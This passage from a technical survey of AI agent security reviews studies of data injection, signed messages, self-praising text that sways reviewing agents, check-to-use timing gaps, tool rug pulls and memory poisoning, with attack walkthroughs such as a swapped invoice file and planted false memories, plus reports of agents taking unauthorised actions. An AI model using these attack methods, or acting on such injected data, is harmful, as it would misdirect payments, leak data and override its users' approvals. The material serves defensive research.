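The gap between 0.2 and 49.1 per cent probably overstates how much more dangerous data injection is. The planted instructions came from a public collection that developers have had since 2024, while the false data was new and aimed at a weakness the researchers had just found. Nasr and colleagues showed that fixed collections make defences against instructions look better than they are. But the comparison shows that training against planted instructions gives little protection against false data.

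Prompt Guard detected 326 of the 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 data attacks. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the false data as the problem in only one of those 14 and gave unrelated reasons for the rest, which could lead the reviewer to look in the wrong place and approve the action.

IsolateGPT fixes the plan in advance but still let 44 attacks through, and CaMeL without policies let 27 through. These attacks succeeded because neither system restricts the values that go into the plan. Progent stopped attacks only where a rule happened to limit the forged value.

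The result for CaMeL's normal mode was due more to the software's implementation than to its design. When the reading model extracted a value from a tool result, the program lost the value's taint label, so the policies treated the value as trusted. The researchers concluded that this was a bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers.

In strict mode, the labels worked as intended, because a false sender that the model extracts from an email's body keeps the body's taint label. None of the 108 attacks succeeded, although a true success rate of 2.7 per cent would still produce that result about one time in 20.

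The strict agent completed 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks, while the agent with no added defence completed 83. The researchers had also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user, which may account for some of the drop.

Random identifiers are a less demanding compromise. With them, the agent completes only about three fewer ordinary tasks, and it needs no additional model. The attacks that still worked mostly added a fake item to a list. For example, if a user asks for the total of all transactions, the model may include a fake transaction even though its field names have the wrong code. A short program that reads the original data with a parser would get the total right, because the fake transaction is only text inside another field. Random identifiers also need named fields, so they cannot protect free-form text.

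Random identifiers, Progent and the two weaker versions of CaMeL each let through between 24 and 31 attacks, too few to rank them with confidence. The results also provide limited evidence about payments, because only nine attacks took place in the bank, compared with 55 in the simulated office, 28 in travel planning and 16 in Slack.

### Signed messages

A runtime can also check where a message came from before the model reads it. Each legitimate source shares a secret key $k$ with the runtime. For a message $m$, the source computes a tag,

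$$t = \text{HMAC}(k, m)$$

and sends it along with the message. HMAC is a standard function that makes it practically impossible to produce the right tag without the key. The runtime computes the tag again and discards the message if the two differ. No language model takes part in the check, so a convincing tone or well-placed punctuation makes no difference.

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) studied this defence against messages that falsely claimed authority, such as a claim in a stored record that a system notice required the agent to delete all files. Unlike the attacks in the previous tests, these messages contained orders, but they also relied on a false claim about their source.

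The largest of these experiments was a simulation with 37 models. Leong prepared conversations that contained a malicious message, then replaced the message with a notice that verification had failed, without computing any signatures. On average, the models called the deletion tool in 45.2 per cent of cases with the message and 2.5 per cent with the notice.

As expected, the attack mostly fails when the model never sees it. The remaining 2.5 per cent came from a few OpenAI models, mostly older ones, which called the deletion tool even though only harmless text remained, such as a general request to go ahead with scheduled maintenance. The eight Anthropic models never called it in either condition. The experiment collected 41,455 responses from only 44 different prompts, so it covers few situations.

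Leong tested real signatures in a smaller experiment with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software rejected all 750 records that were unsigned, forged, altered, out of date or already used. As Leong points out, the checks reject such records by design, so the result shows that the software worked as intended but doesn't show how well it would withstand a determined attacker. These figures come from the study's October 2026 revision, which withdrew several claims made in the August version.

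In another 42 trials, a legitimate tool signed text that an attacker had written. In the text, the attacker asked the agent to delete files in a certain folder, and the agent deleted files in 31 of the trials. Neither the signature check nor the permission check prevented this, because the signature was valid and the agent was allowed to delete files in that folder.

The same difficulty limits how well signatures protect against agent data injection. Suppose the company's mail service signs every message it delivers. The attacker's email passed through that service, so its tag is correct, and the tag covers the whole message, including the fake second email in the body. The model can misread a signed message as easily as an unsigned one. Signing would help if the runtime used a parser to take the sender's address from the signed record and enforced the rule about bank details itself. It also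 helps against an outsider inserting a complete false message into a channel between two agents, as long as every message on that channel needs a tag.

### Text that forges nothing but sways a judgment

Some hostile text can sway an agent's judgment without giving it orders or posing as trusted data. Qu and colleagues illustrate judgment integrity with a scientific paper that praises itself. The reviewing agent may correctly understand that the praise comes from the paper's author and still give a higher score. The same researchers also describe product reviews worded to make a shopping agent misjudge quality. Choi and colleagues mention an attack on résumé screening that uses hidden text, such as invented work experience. They distinguish it from agent data injection because the model correctly treats the text as part of the applicant's résumé.

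Each kind of hostile text leads to a different mistake:

| What the attacker writes | The model's mistake |
|---|---|
| An order in an email | It takes the order for part of its task |
| A fake result of a supplier lookup | It takes the sender's words for company data |
| A false account number on an invoice | It believes a false claim |
| Praise for a paper, inside the paper | It gives weight to a claim that should not count |

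The defences against forged data do not prevent the last mistake. A random code or a signature can confirm that the praise is part of the submitted paper, but nobody disputes that. A taint label can record that the agent's score depends on an untrusted document, but the score in every honest review does too. Moving the paper to a model without tools only moves the judgment to that model.

Qu and colleagues explain why protecting a review is harder than protecting a tool call. In a tool call, the recipient's address is a separate value that software can compare with an approved list. In a review, the untrusted text is the evidence, so the agent must let it influence the result. Limits on the agent's actions do not help either, since the agent can write a generous review using only the tools it is allowed to use.

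### Manipulation and ordinary persuasion

Authors, sellers and job applicants have always tried to make a good impression, and most of what they write to do so is legitimate. Qu and colleagues judge additions by their relevance, holding that an addition should not sway the agent if it would not sway a correct reasoner.

This rule works well in an experiment. A researcher can add a sentence of empty praise to a copy of each paper in a set and compare the agent's scores for the two versions. Because the researcher wrote the sentence, they know it has no bearing on the quality of the work. A model may score the same paper differently on different runs, so the researcher has to compare averages instead of expecting identical scores. Small biases take many papers to detect. If scores for the same paper typically vary by one point between runs, a test needs about 175 pairs to have an 80 per cent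 chance of detecting a bias of 0.3 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

In ordinary use, however, the agent receives only one version of the paper, and nobody has marked the irrelevant sentences. To identify them, the agent would have to know what a correct reasoner would conclude, which is what the user asked it to find out.

Relevance also depends on the user's purpose. An award mentioned in a paper, if real, is some evidence of quality. It might reasonably influence someone choosing what to read, but it should not influence a reviewer whose job is to check the proofs. Similarly, a shopper may want to know that 10,000 people bought a product, but a safety inspector should ignore that number.

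Other signs of manipulation are easier to detect but cover only some of the cases. White text on a white background is suspicious because honest writers usually have no reason to hide text from human readers. But a visible boast can sway the agent too, and some hidden text on web pages is legitimate, such as image descriptions for blind visitors. Invented work experience is dishonest whether a person or a model reads it, but exposing it requires a call to the former employer, not just an analysis of the wording.

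Another option is to compare the agent with a careful person. If one line of praise raises the score a model gives a paper by two points but does not sway expert reviewers, the model has a fault that its developer should correct. People are also susceptible to praise, though, so agreement with human reviewers does not prove that a judgment is sound. An author with access to the same model can also test hundreds of versions of an abstract in private and submit the one that scores highest, which would not be possible with a human reviewer. Each version might still pass as ordinary academic self-promotion.

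Qu and colleagues answer the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful by arguing that its difficulty is a reason to define it, because designers may otherwise overlook the gap. That is a good reason to name the problem, but an agent still needs a way to decide which sentences to ignore. Wording alone is often not enough to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The distinction becomes clearer once the user says what should count, for example that a reviewer should consider only the proofs and the data.

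This difficulty does not arise with agent data injection, because the mail service records which words came from the sender and which fields it filled in itself. Ordinary software can use that record to check whether a model has confused the two. No comparable record exists of which sentences in a paper should influence its reviewer.

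## Data and tools that change after they were checked

An agent can check genuine data correctly and still do harm, because the data may change before the agent acts on it. The time between the check and the action is the check-to-use gap. Security researchers call the resulting flaw TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use", and studied it in file systems long before AI agents existed.

In the classic case, a program with administrator rights saves text on behalf of ordinary users. It checks whether the user may write to the file with a certain name, then opens the file with that name and writes to it. Between the check and the opening, the user replaces the file with a link of the same name to the system's password file. The program follows the link and overwrites the password file, which the user had no right to change. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains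 that a file name is not a stable reference to a particular file. A program can avoid the problem by opening the file once and doing everything else through that open file, or by using a system call that checks and acts in a single operation.

Data that changes after it was checked differs from indirect prompt injection because it may be true and harmless when the agent reads it. It may contain no instruction for a classifier to detect and no forged sender for a signature check to expose. There may be no attacker, since a colleague can edit a spreadsheet or a shop can raise a price between the agent's check and its action.

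### Why agents widen the gap

A conventional program usually acts within a fraction of a second of its check, but an agent takes longer because the model must first read the result and choose the next step. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and worked from screenshots. Over ten desktop tasks, the time between screenshot and click averaged 6.5 seconds, with a maximum of 13.2.

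Tool calls are also separate operations, so nothing locks a supplier's record between the invoice assistant's lookup and its transfer order. The gap between reading data and acting on it can be much longer than one pass through the loop, because the context keeps old results. An agent may act at step 30 on a price it read at step 3, or wait overnight for a manager's approval before acting.

### TOCTOU-Bench: an early measurement

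*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first dedicated study of this flaw in language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and kept 66 after removing unsuitable ones, such as those with only one tool call. They read each task's reference sequence of tool calls and labelled 56 tasks as vulnerable, meaning that a later call relied on something an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. A vulnerable task gives an attacker an opportunity, but the label doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

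They tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- **State integrity monitoring.** GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions in advance and lists pairs of tools that could form a risky check and use. The runtime stops the agent when its calls match a pair. The monitor detected 25 per cent of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14 per cent of the vulnerable plans that the agent actually made.
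- **Tool fusing.** The runtime replaces a risky pair with one combined tool, so the model does not stop to think between the two calls. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent, a difference of about three runs on 66 tasks. The paper does not explain why the starting figure is so far below the 55 vulnerable plans, so the drop is weak evidence.

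The result for tool fusing is more convincing because fusing removes the main cause of the delay. But the model can no longer read the first result before the second call runs, so if the payment depends on what the lookup returns, someone has to write that condition into the combined tool.

### Pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues studied the same flaw in agents that use a web browser. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent observes it and $s_u$ the state when the agent acts. $\text{Bind}(a,s)$ is the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The agent is vulnerable when

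$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Bind}(a,s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a,s_u)$$

The two conditions are that the page has changed and that the same action now has a different target. A new advertisement at the bottom of the page meets only the first.

For their benchmark, DynWeb, the researchers built nine test pages and added five tasks on real websites. The cases cover three kinds of change:

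- **Changes to the interface.** A subscription pop-up appears where the link to an article was, so the agent's click lands on the pop-up. Unlike the fake "Read More" button in the product review, the pop-up is a real part of the page.
- **Changes to data.** The user sets a limit of $600 for a plane ticket. The agent reads a price of $500, which rises to $700 before it clicks "buy".
- **Expiring states.** A one-time login code runs out while the model is thinking. The agent may then request new codes and miss the deadline again and again.

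All ten open-source agents in the study failed every test with changing data or an expiring state, and seven also failed every interface test. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) select an element by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. If the element disappears, their click usually fails instead of hitting something else. Selecting by identity does not help when the button stays in place and the price beside it changes. Some of the failures are mild. For example, in one test on a real website, the agent fails if it reports a share price a few seconds out of date.

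Jiang and colleagues' defence checks the page just before the agent acts. While the model is generating its next action, standard browser functions record changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If they record a change before the agent acts, the runtime cancels the action and alerts the user. When the researchers added this check to one of the agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, no change led to a wrong action. A warning in the system prompt made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

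A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. The researchers simulated an attacker who knows that the agent takes 10 to 15 seconds to plan and times a page change to fall in this gap. If planning times were spread evenly across that range, the attacker's best chance would be 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 per cent. The researchers tried two timing strategies 1,000 times each; one succeeded twice and the other three times. At those rates, an attacker could still succeed 2,000 to 3,000 times on a website that agents visit a million times.

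Every test case contained a change, so a system that cancelled every action would have scored just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent, but they did not measure how often this happens.

Monitoring the page also misses changes outside it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Android agents that shares its short title with Lilienthal and Hong's paper, points out that Android delivers a tap to whatever is at that point on the screen when the tap happens. Xu tested a similar attack on desktop computers, assuming the attacker already had a program running on the machine. One second after the agent's screenshot, the program put a window over a shop's "Place Order" button. When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, its click landed on the window in all 45 trials.

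Xu's defence checks, just before the agent clicks, whether the screen or the list of open windows has changed since the model viewed them. It stopped all 180 attacks that used windows or notifications, but almost none that put a transparent layer over the web page, because the layer didn't change how the page looked. A desktop agent therefore needs to monitor both the screen and the page's code.

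### Tools that change after approval

A user's approval of a tool can go out of date in the same way. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) traces the problems of stale files, altered web pages and altered tools to the same fault of checking something once and trusting it forever. But researchers study these problems separately and rarely apply a remedy for one to the others.

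In a "rug pull", a provider alters a tool after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". After approval, the provider changes it to also search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds. The name and version number stay the same, so the client (the program that connects the agent to the tool) does not ask for approval again. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. The provider may also change the tool's code, the server's address or a package the tool depends on, without changing the definition.

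*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for related flaws, all since fixed, that let Cursor, Claude Code or OpenClaw do something the user's approval did not cover. In 12 of them, nothing had changed, and the approval had never matched the action. In the other five, the approval still applied after the approved item had changed. Cursor, for instance, still treated an MCP entry as approved after someone had edited the command it ran, and OpenClaw ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it.

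Most changes to tools are not malicious. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised, 40.6 per cent had changed a description or destination but kept the same identifiers, and 4.2 per cent (370 servers) had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry does not record tool definitions, so it cannot show when they change.

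Malicious changes may be rare by comparison, since most of the hostile components in Ox Security's survey were malicious from the first version observed.

### Pinning, hashes and renewed approval

The usual remedy is to tie the approval to exactly what the user approved. The client can pin a version, installing only that version until someone approves another. It can also store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's files or description. Any change to the content changes the hash, so the client can block the tool and ask for approval again.

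The amount of review needed depends on how often tools change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that 11.9 per cent of registry entries changed within 30 days. At that rate, a company with 20 servers would review two or three changed entries a month. Tool definitions may change more often than the registry shows. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools in its sample and retired another 22.1 per cent. Frequent approval requests would again tempt users to approve changes without reading them. Kraishan suggests that registries publish the differences between versions so that clients can show users what has changed.

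Pinning and hashing also miss some changes. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, with every server pinned to a fixed version. The responses from seven tools changed. Three were weather tools with new content, and one was a documentation service whose recommendations changed. The other three changed after reinstallation because the pinned package allowed a range of versions for a dependency. The study found no evidence of malice, but a malicious change could get past a version pin in the same way.

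Remotely hosted tools are the hardest to pin because the code runs on the provider's machine. The user has no copy to keep or hash, and the provider can replace the code at any time without changing the tool's description.

| Remedy | Tool on the user's machine | Tool on the provider's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Fixes the tool's own code, but not always the packages it uses | Relies on the provider to keep running that version |
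| Hash of the code | Detects any change to the files it covers | Not possible |
| Hash of the description | Detects a change in what the model reads about the tool | The same |
| Pinned server address | Not needed | Detects a move to another host, but not new code on the same host |
| Testing behaviour | Detects a change if a test request triggers it | The same |

Chen and colleagues propose testing a tool's behaviour. When the user approves a tool, their system, ProbeID, records its responses to a set of test requests. It later repeats a secret selection of those requests and blocks the tool if the responses differ too much. The researchers tried this with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some tools with altered versions that returned wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests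 never triggered the change. The benchmark scored every task as a success with and without ProbeID, so a company that only checks whether jobs finish would not notice the errors.

Behaviour tests also miss a tool that gives the right answers while secretly copying the user's data elsewhere. The tests must be safe to repeat, so a company could test a payment tool only in a simulated bank.

### An invoice replaced before payment

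Suppose the company keeps its invoices in a shared folder, and its payment tool accepts a file name and reads the amount and account number from the file. An attacker with access to the folder could proceed like this:

1. The assistant opens the supplier's invoice. It is genuine, and the account number matches the company's records.
2. While the model prepares its next call, the attacker replaces the file with another of the same name that has a different account number.
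3. The assistant asks the tool to pay the invoice with that name.
4. The tool reads the new file and sends the money to the attacker.

The assistant's context contains only the genuine invoice, so its reasoning looks correct even afterwards.

The best protection against changes to the file is to act on the copy the assistant checked. The runtime saves the file when the assistant first opens it, and the payment tool reads only that saved copy, so later changes to the folder don't affect the payment. The original four-step invoice job already works in a similar way, because the model passes the bank the account number itself.

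The assistant has to recheck facts that need to be current instead of relying on a saved copy. Since the copy was saved, the manager may have withdrawn approval, a colleague may have paid the invoice, or the supplier may have reported that its account is compromised. Leaving these checks to the model is unreliable. Santos-Grueiro ran agents through tasks in which an approval, or something it depended on, changed partway through. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol took an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, although there were some changes they could not see. With a timely notice, the numbers fell to one and zero. When the agents received no notice but could look up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol usually did so and took two unauthorised actions, while Sonnet 5.5 still took 22.

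Even if the runtime does the second check, something can change between that check and the payment. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this on a real database with 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They made each change at the worst possible moment, just before the write:

| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all cases | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
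|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| A separate check, then the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| The write goes ahead only if the record's version is the same | 0% | 80% |
| The write goes ahead only if the relevant facts still hold | 0% | 0% |

With this timing, a separate check was no better than no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2 per cent of writes were unsafe with a separate check, compared with up to 66 per cent without one. A separate check is therefore useful against accidental changes but weaker against someone who can time the change. On web pages it may be the only option, because browsers offer no way to check and click in one operation.

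The last two methods in the table make the check part of the write, so nothing can change in between. Comparing versions is simple, but it blocks the payment even if a colleague has only added a comment to the record. Comparing facts avoids this, but someone has to list the facts that matter. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that were not on their list, such as an approval that expires. Comparing facts missed all five, while comparing versions caught three.

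The runtime should also keep its own copy of the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number from the model's request instead, 4.9 per cent of the writes were unsafe, because some of the small models tested miscopied the number and the wrong number happened to match that of the changed record.

For the invoice, the company's payment system could be set to order the transfer only if the invoice is unpaid, the approval still stands and the account number on file matches the one on the saved copy. The system can check these facts and order the transfer in one operation if all three are in the same database. If a separate service handles approvals, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a signed permission for one exact payment that expires soon after it is issued. The payment system uses up the reservation in the same operation that orders the transfer. Santos-Grueiro proved, and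 checked by computer, that nobody can use a reservation twice or for a different payment, as long as the services are honest and every payment goes through this check. A manager who withdraws approval after the service has issued the reservation may still be too late, because the reservation remains valid until it expires.

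## Stored notes, summaries and messages between agents

Agents also act on text they wrote themselves. An assistant may summarise a web page, save a note based on the summary, and months later treat the note as its own knowledge, with no record that a stranger wrote the page. An attacker can use this process to plant a harmful entry, which researchers call memory poisoning. The entry can take effect long after the page has left the context, with no further action by the attacker.

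### How a claim loses its source

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow whenever anyone sets up a monitor. The model that writes the agent's memory turns this into a note about the user's own workflow, which keeps the recommendation but attributes it to the user. This can happen without anyone tricking the model, because summaries leave out details and the source is easy to omit.

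In one test based on AgentDojo, 99 per cent of the malicious cases produced a note that presented an outsider's text as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The agent took the harmful action in only 8 per cent of them, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the memory is free of such notes. Qwen2.5-3B, a small and old model, wrote the notes, and its prompt did not ask it to track sources. The 99 per cent figure therefore shows what can happen without such tracking rather than what current products do.

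### Where agents store what they read

Six kinds of stored or forwarded text can carry a false entry:

| Carrier | Who writes it | Who reads it | How long a false entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The agent, or a separate program that extracts facts from its sessions | The agent in later sessions | Until it expires or someone deletes it |
| Summary of a full context | A model, when the runtime requests it | The agent, for the rest of the job | Until the job ends, or longer if the runtime saves the summary |
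| Plans, task lists and saved procedures | The agent | The agent at later steps, or in later jobs that match a saved procedure | Until the job ends for a task list; indefinitely for a saved procedure |
| Retrieval database (documents the runtime searches for relevant passages) | Staff, automatic imports and sometimes users | Every agent that searches it | Until someone removes the document |
| Shared files | Every person and agent with editing rights | Everyone with access | Until someone corrects the file and any copies |
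| Replies from subordinate agents | The subordinate agent | The agent that delegated the work | Until the job ends, or longer if the agent saves the reply |

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on several of these carriers in two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. Each attack was in content the agent read during a task, such as a document or an email. The researchers then checked the agent's memory for the planted entry and started a new session on a related subject to see whether the entry affected the agent's behaviour.

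| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used later, if saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used later, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| An order that takes effect when the user next says something like "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A claim repeated so that the context summary keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
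| A false record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| An extra step in a job that the agent saves as a procedure | – | – | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES is easier to poison because it saves more freely and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, features that also help it learn from experience. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

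An attacker can get a claim into a context summary by repeating it several times in different words, because the model treats repeated claims as important and keeps them. The attacker can also make the text long enough to fill the context, so that the runtime requests a summary while the claim is still in it.

Saved procedures are the most direct way to attack an agent's plans, because the agent follows them step by step. HERMES revises its procedures after using them. Dash and colleagues point out that it treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so a harmful step can become more firmly established each time it runs. An ordinary task list poses a similar but shorter-lived risk. If the invoice assistant adds an attacker's test payment to its list, it will later read the payment as part of its own plan.

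Filters that look for planted instructions miss many of these attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four filters. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84 per cent of the attacks that used explicit orders or repetition, but only 43 per cent of the false facts, false records and harmful procedures. Retraining or adapting three of the filters for memory attacks helped little overall.

### What access the attacker needs

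Early studies often assumed that the attacker could write to an agent's memory or knowledge base. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker adds entries that stay dormant until a query contains a chosen trigger. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a direct attack. A company can make it much harder by restricting who may edit the database.

MINJA (2025) needs less access. The attacker uses the agent like any other user and asks questions that lead it to save harmful records, which it later retrieves for someone else. Chu reports that 98.2 per cent of these injections succeeded, meaning that the record entered the memory, not that it later caused harm. The attack requires the attacker and the victim to share a memory.

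*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants a false memory about a user through a document the user gives to an assistant. The attacker needs no write access or account. The researchers added a passage to news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to make the assistant save the false memory. A language model had refined the passage by trial and error until the same template worked with many documents and false memories.

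They tested six models in two stages. First they measured how often the assistant saved the memory. For the second stage, they put false memories into the store themselves, so that each model faced the same number, and gave the agent new tasks without the document. These are the results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files:

| Model | False memory saved | Memory followed in a related task, once retrieved |
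|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the false memories but followed most of those it found in its store. Being able to reject a suspicious document therefore protects a model much less once the document's claim is in its memory. The full attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5 per cent of unrelated ones.

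Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. The false memory was saved in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude with Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in their earlier tests, which explains why Claude did so badly here despite doing well in the table. The results show that the attack works on real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

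Telling the assistant not to save memories from outside documents helped some models more than others. With an optimised version of this instruction, Kimi K2.6 saved false memories about behaviour and preferences 6 per cent of the time, down from 95 per cent. When the researchers adapted the attack to the instruction, the rate rose to 65 per cent.

### How long one poisoned result lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effects of a single poisoned tool result across sequences of up to 60 sessions. Each session was one AgentDojo task with a fresh context, but the agent's memory carried over between sessions. In the main tests, the agent read the attacker's text during the first task and never saw the original again. The study compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model.

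They used a simple attack and an optimised one, which GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten after practice runs against each system. For tasks of the same kind as the first, the results were:

| Memory system | What it stores | Later tasks affected, simple attack | Later tasks affected, optimised attack | Poisoned retrievals that included a later copy, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21% | 44% | 63% |
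| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 8% | 9% | 37% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory, one always in the context | 15% | 46% | 54% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 8% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 20% | 30% | 52% |

The last column measures how the poison spreads within one memory. After an agent acts on a poisoned note, it may save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the same instruction. Several notes that repeat the instruction can also make it look like an established practice.

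Graphiti did best because of how it retrieves information, even though it stored the poison in nearly every run. In one run the researchers inspected, it had saved the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that didn't include the text.

With the optimised attack, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 4 to 26 per cent of the sessions in which it first read the text. In all five systems, the attack affected a higher share of later tasks, so a test that ends with the first session would miss much of the harm.

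The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, affecting at most 5 per cent of later tasks, and none with Letta, where it had been most effective before. But each sequence had many tasks, and with Memora the attack still succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of sequences. An agent is probably easiest to poison when its memory is new.

### Spread from one agent to another

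When a subordinate agent summarizes ten web pages in one paragraph, it mixes their contents and removes most signs of who wrote what. In the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a database agent passed on a planted instruction in such a summary to a messaging agent, which treated the instruction as part of its user's request.

A shared memory can have the same effect without any direct message. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) highlights the step at which a private note becomes shared, because a second agent may then rely on evidence the first collected for a different purpose. For example, a research agent might note a supplier's supposed new account number as background for a report. If the note goes into a shared store, a payment agent may use the number to send money.

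Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this risk. In some of their sequences, the agent used a single memory while alternating between office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. In four of the five systems, an attack aimed at one kind of work also took effect during another, though less often. One agent did all the work, but several agents sharing that memory would have had access to the same notes.

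There is less direct evidence on how attacks spread between agents than on attacks on a single agent's memory. Chu classified 116 papers published up to April 2026 by which part of the system they concerned and how quickly the threat took effect. Only 9 of the 144 classifications fell in the group that includes slow-acting attacks on cooperating agents.

### Labels that stay with a note

The taint labels that protect data within one task can also protect a memory, if the runtime saves them with each note. Xu and colleagues give every source a level of authority. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. For a claim $q$ in a note $m$, the rule is

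$$\text{auth}(q,m) \preceq \min\{\text{auth}(o) : o \in \text{supp}(q)\}$$

where $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of sources that support the claim. Rewriting a claim can never give it more authority than its weakest source has. The rule applies to each claim separately, so a note can contain a trusted postal address from the company's records and an untrusted account number from an email.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the authority of the claims the call relies on. An agent may look something up based on an external claim, but to pay, send or delete anything, or to change a password, it needs a claim that the user has confirmed. A person can raise a claim's authority by confirming it, but the model cannot.

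The labels have to be kept outside the text of the note. When Xu and colleagues had the model write the source into the note but left out the check, attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of the synthetic cases, at least as often as with ordinary notes. With labels and the check, no attack succeeded and the agent completed every confirmed task. This result follows largely from the test's design, because the harmless tasks came with a recorded confirmation and the attacks did not. The test doesn't show how often real users would have to confirm tasks.

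The system also needs accurate labels. When 20 per cent of notes had lost their source, it still blocked every attack but completed only 81 per cent of the confirmed tasks. When 10 per cent of the confirmations were forged, about 9 per cent of attacks succeeded.

In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), the runtime signs every note and records which earlier notes influenced it. A signature alone cannot expose a poisoned summary, because the agent did write it. In scripted tests without a language model, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, while signatures combined with the record of influence stopped all three.

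One difficulty is deciding when an old note has influenced a new one. MemLineage can have a second model estimate the influence as a number between 0 and 1, and an untrusted label carries over only if the number is above a threshold. In one simulation, the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 per cent with each rewriting, so after $K$ rewritings it is

$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rewritings ($w_4 \approx 0.31$) and disappears at the fifth ($w_5 \approx 0.22$). The system then treats the note as trusted. A lower threshold keeps the label for longer but also marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

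### Separate stores for each user

Giving every user a separate memory stops attacks like MINJA, because the attacker's questions then affect only the attacker's own notes. It doesn't stop the attack by Pulipaka and colleagues, in which the victim's own assistant reads the hostile document and saves the false memory to the victim's store. Separation also prevents colleagues from benefiting from each other's notes, and that benefit may be the reason for giving a team an agent. A compromise is to keep notes private by default and check them before sharing. The survey on long-term memory describes one such system, *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which checks notes when an agent first saves them, when they become shared, and when another agent uses them.

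### A-MemGuard: comparing memories with each other

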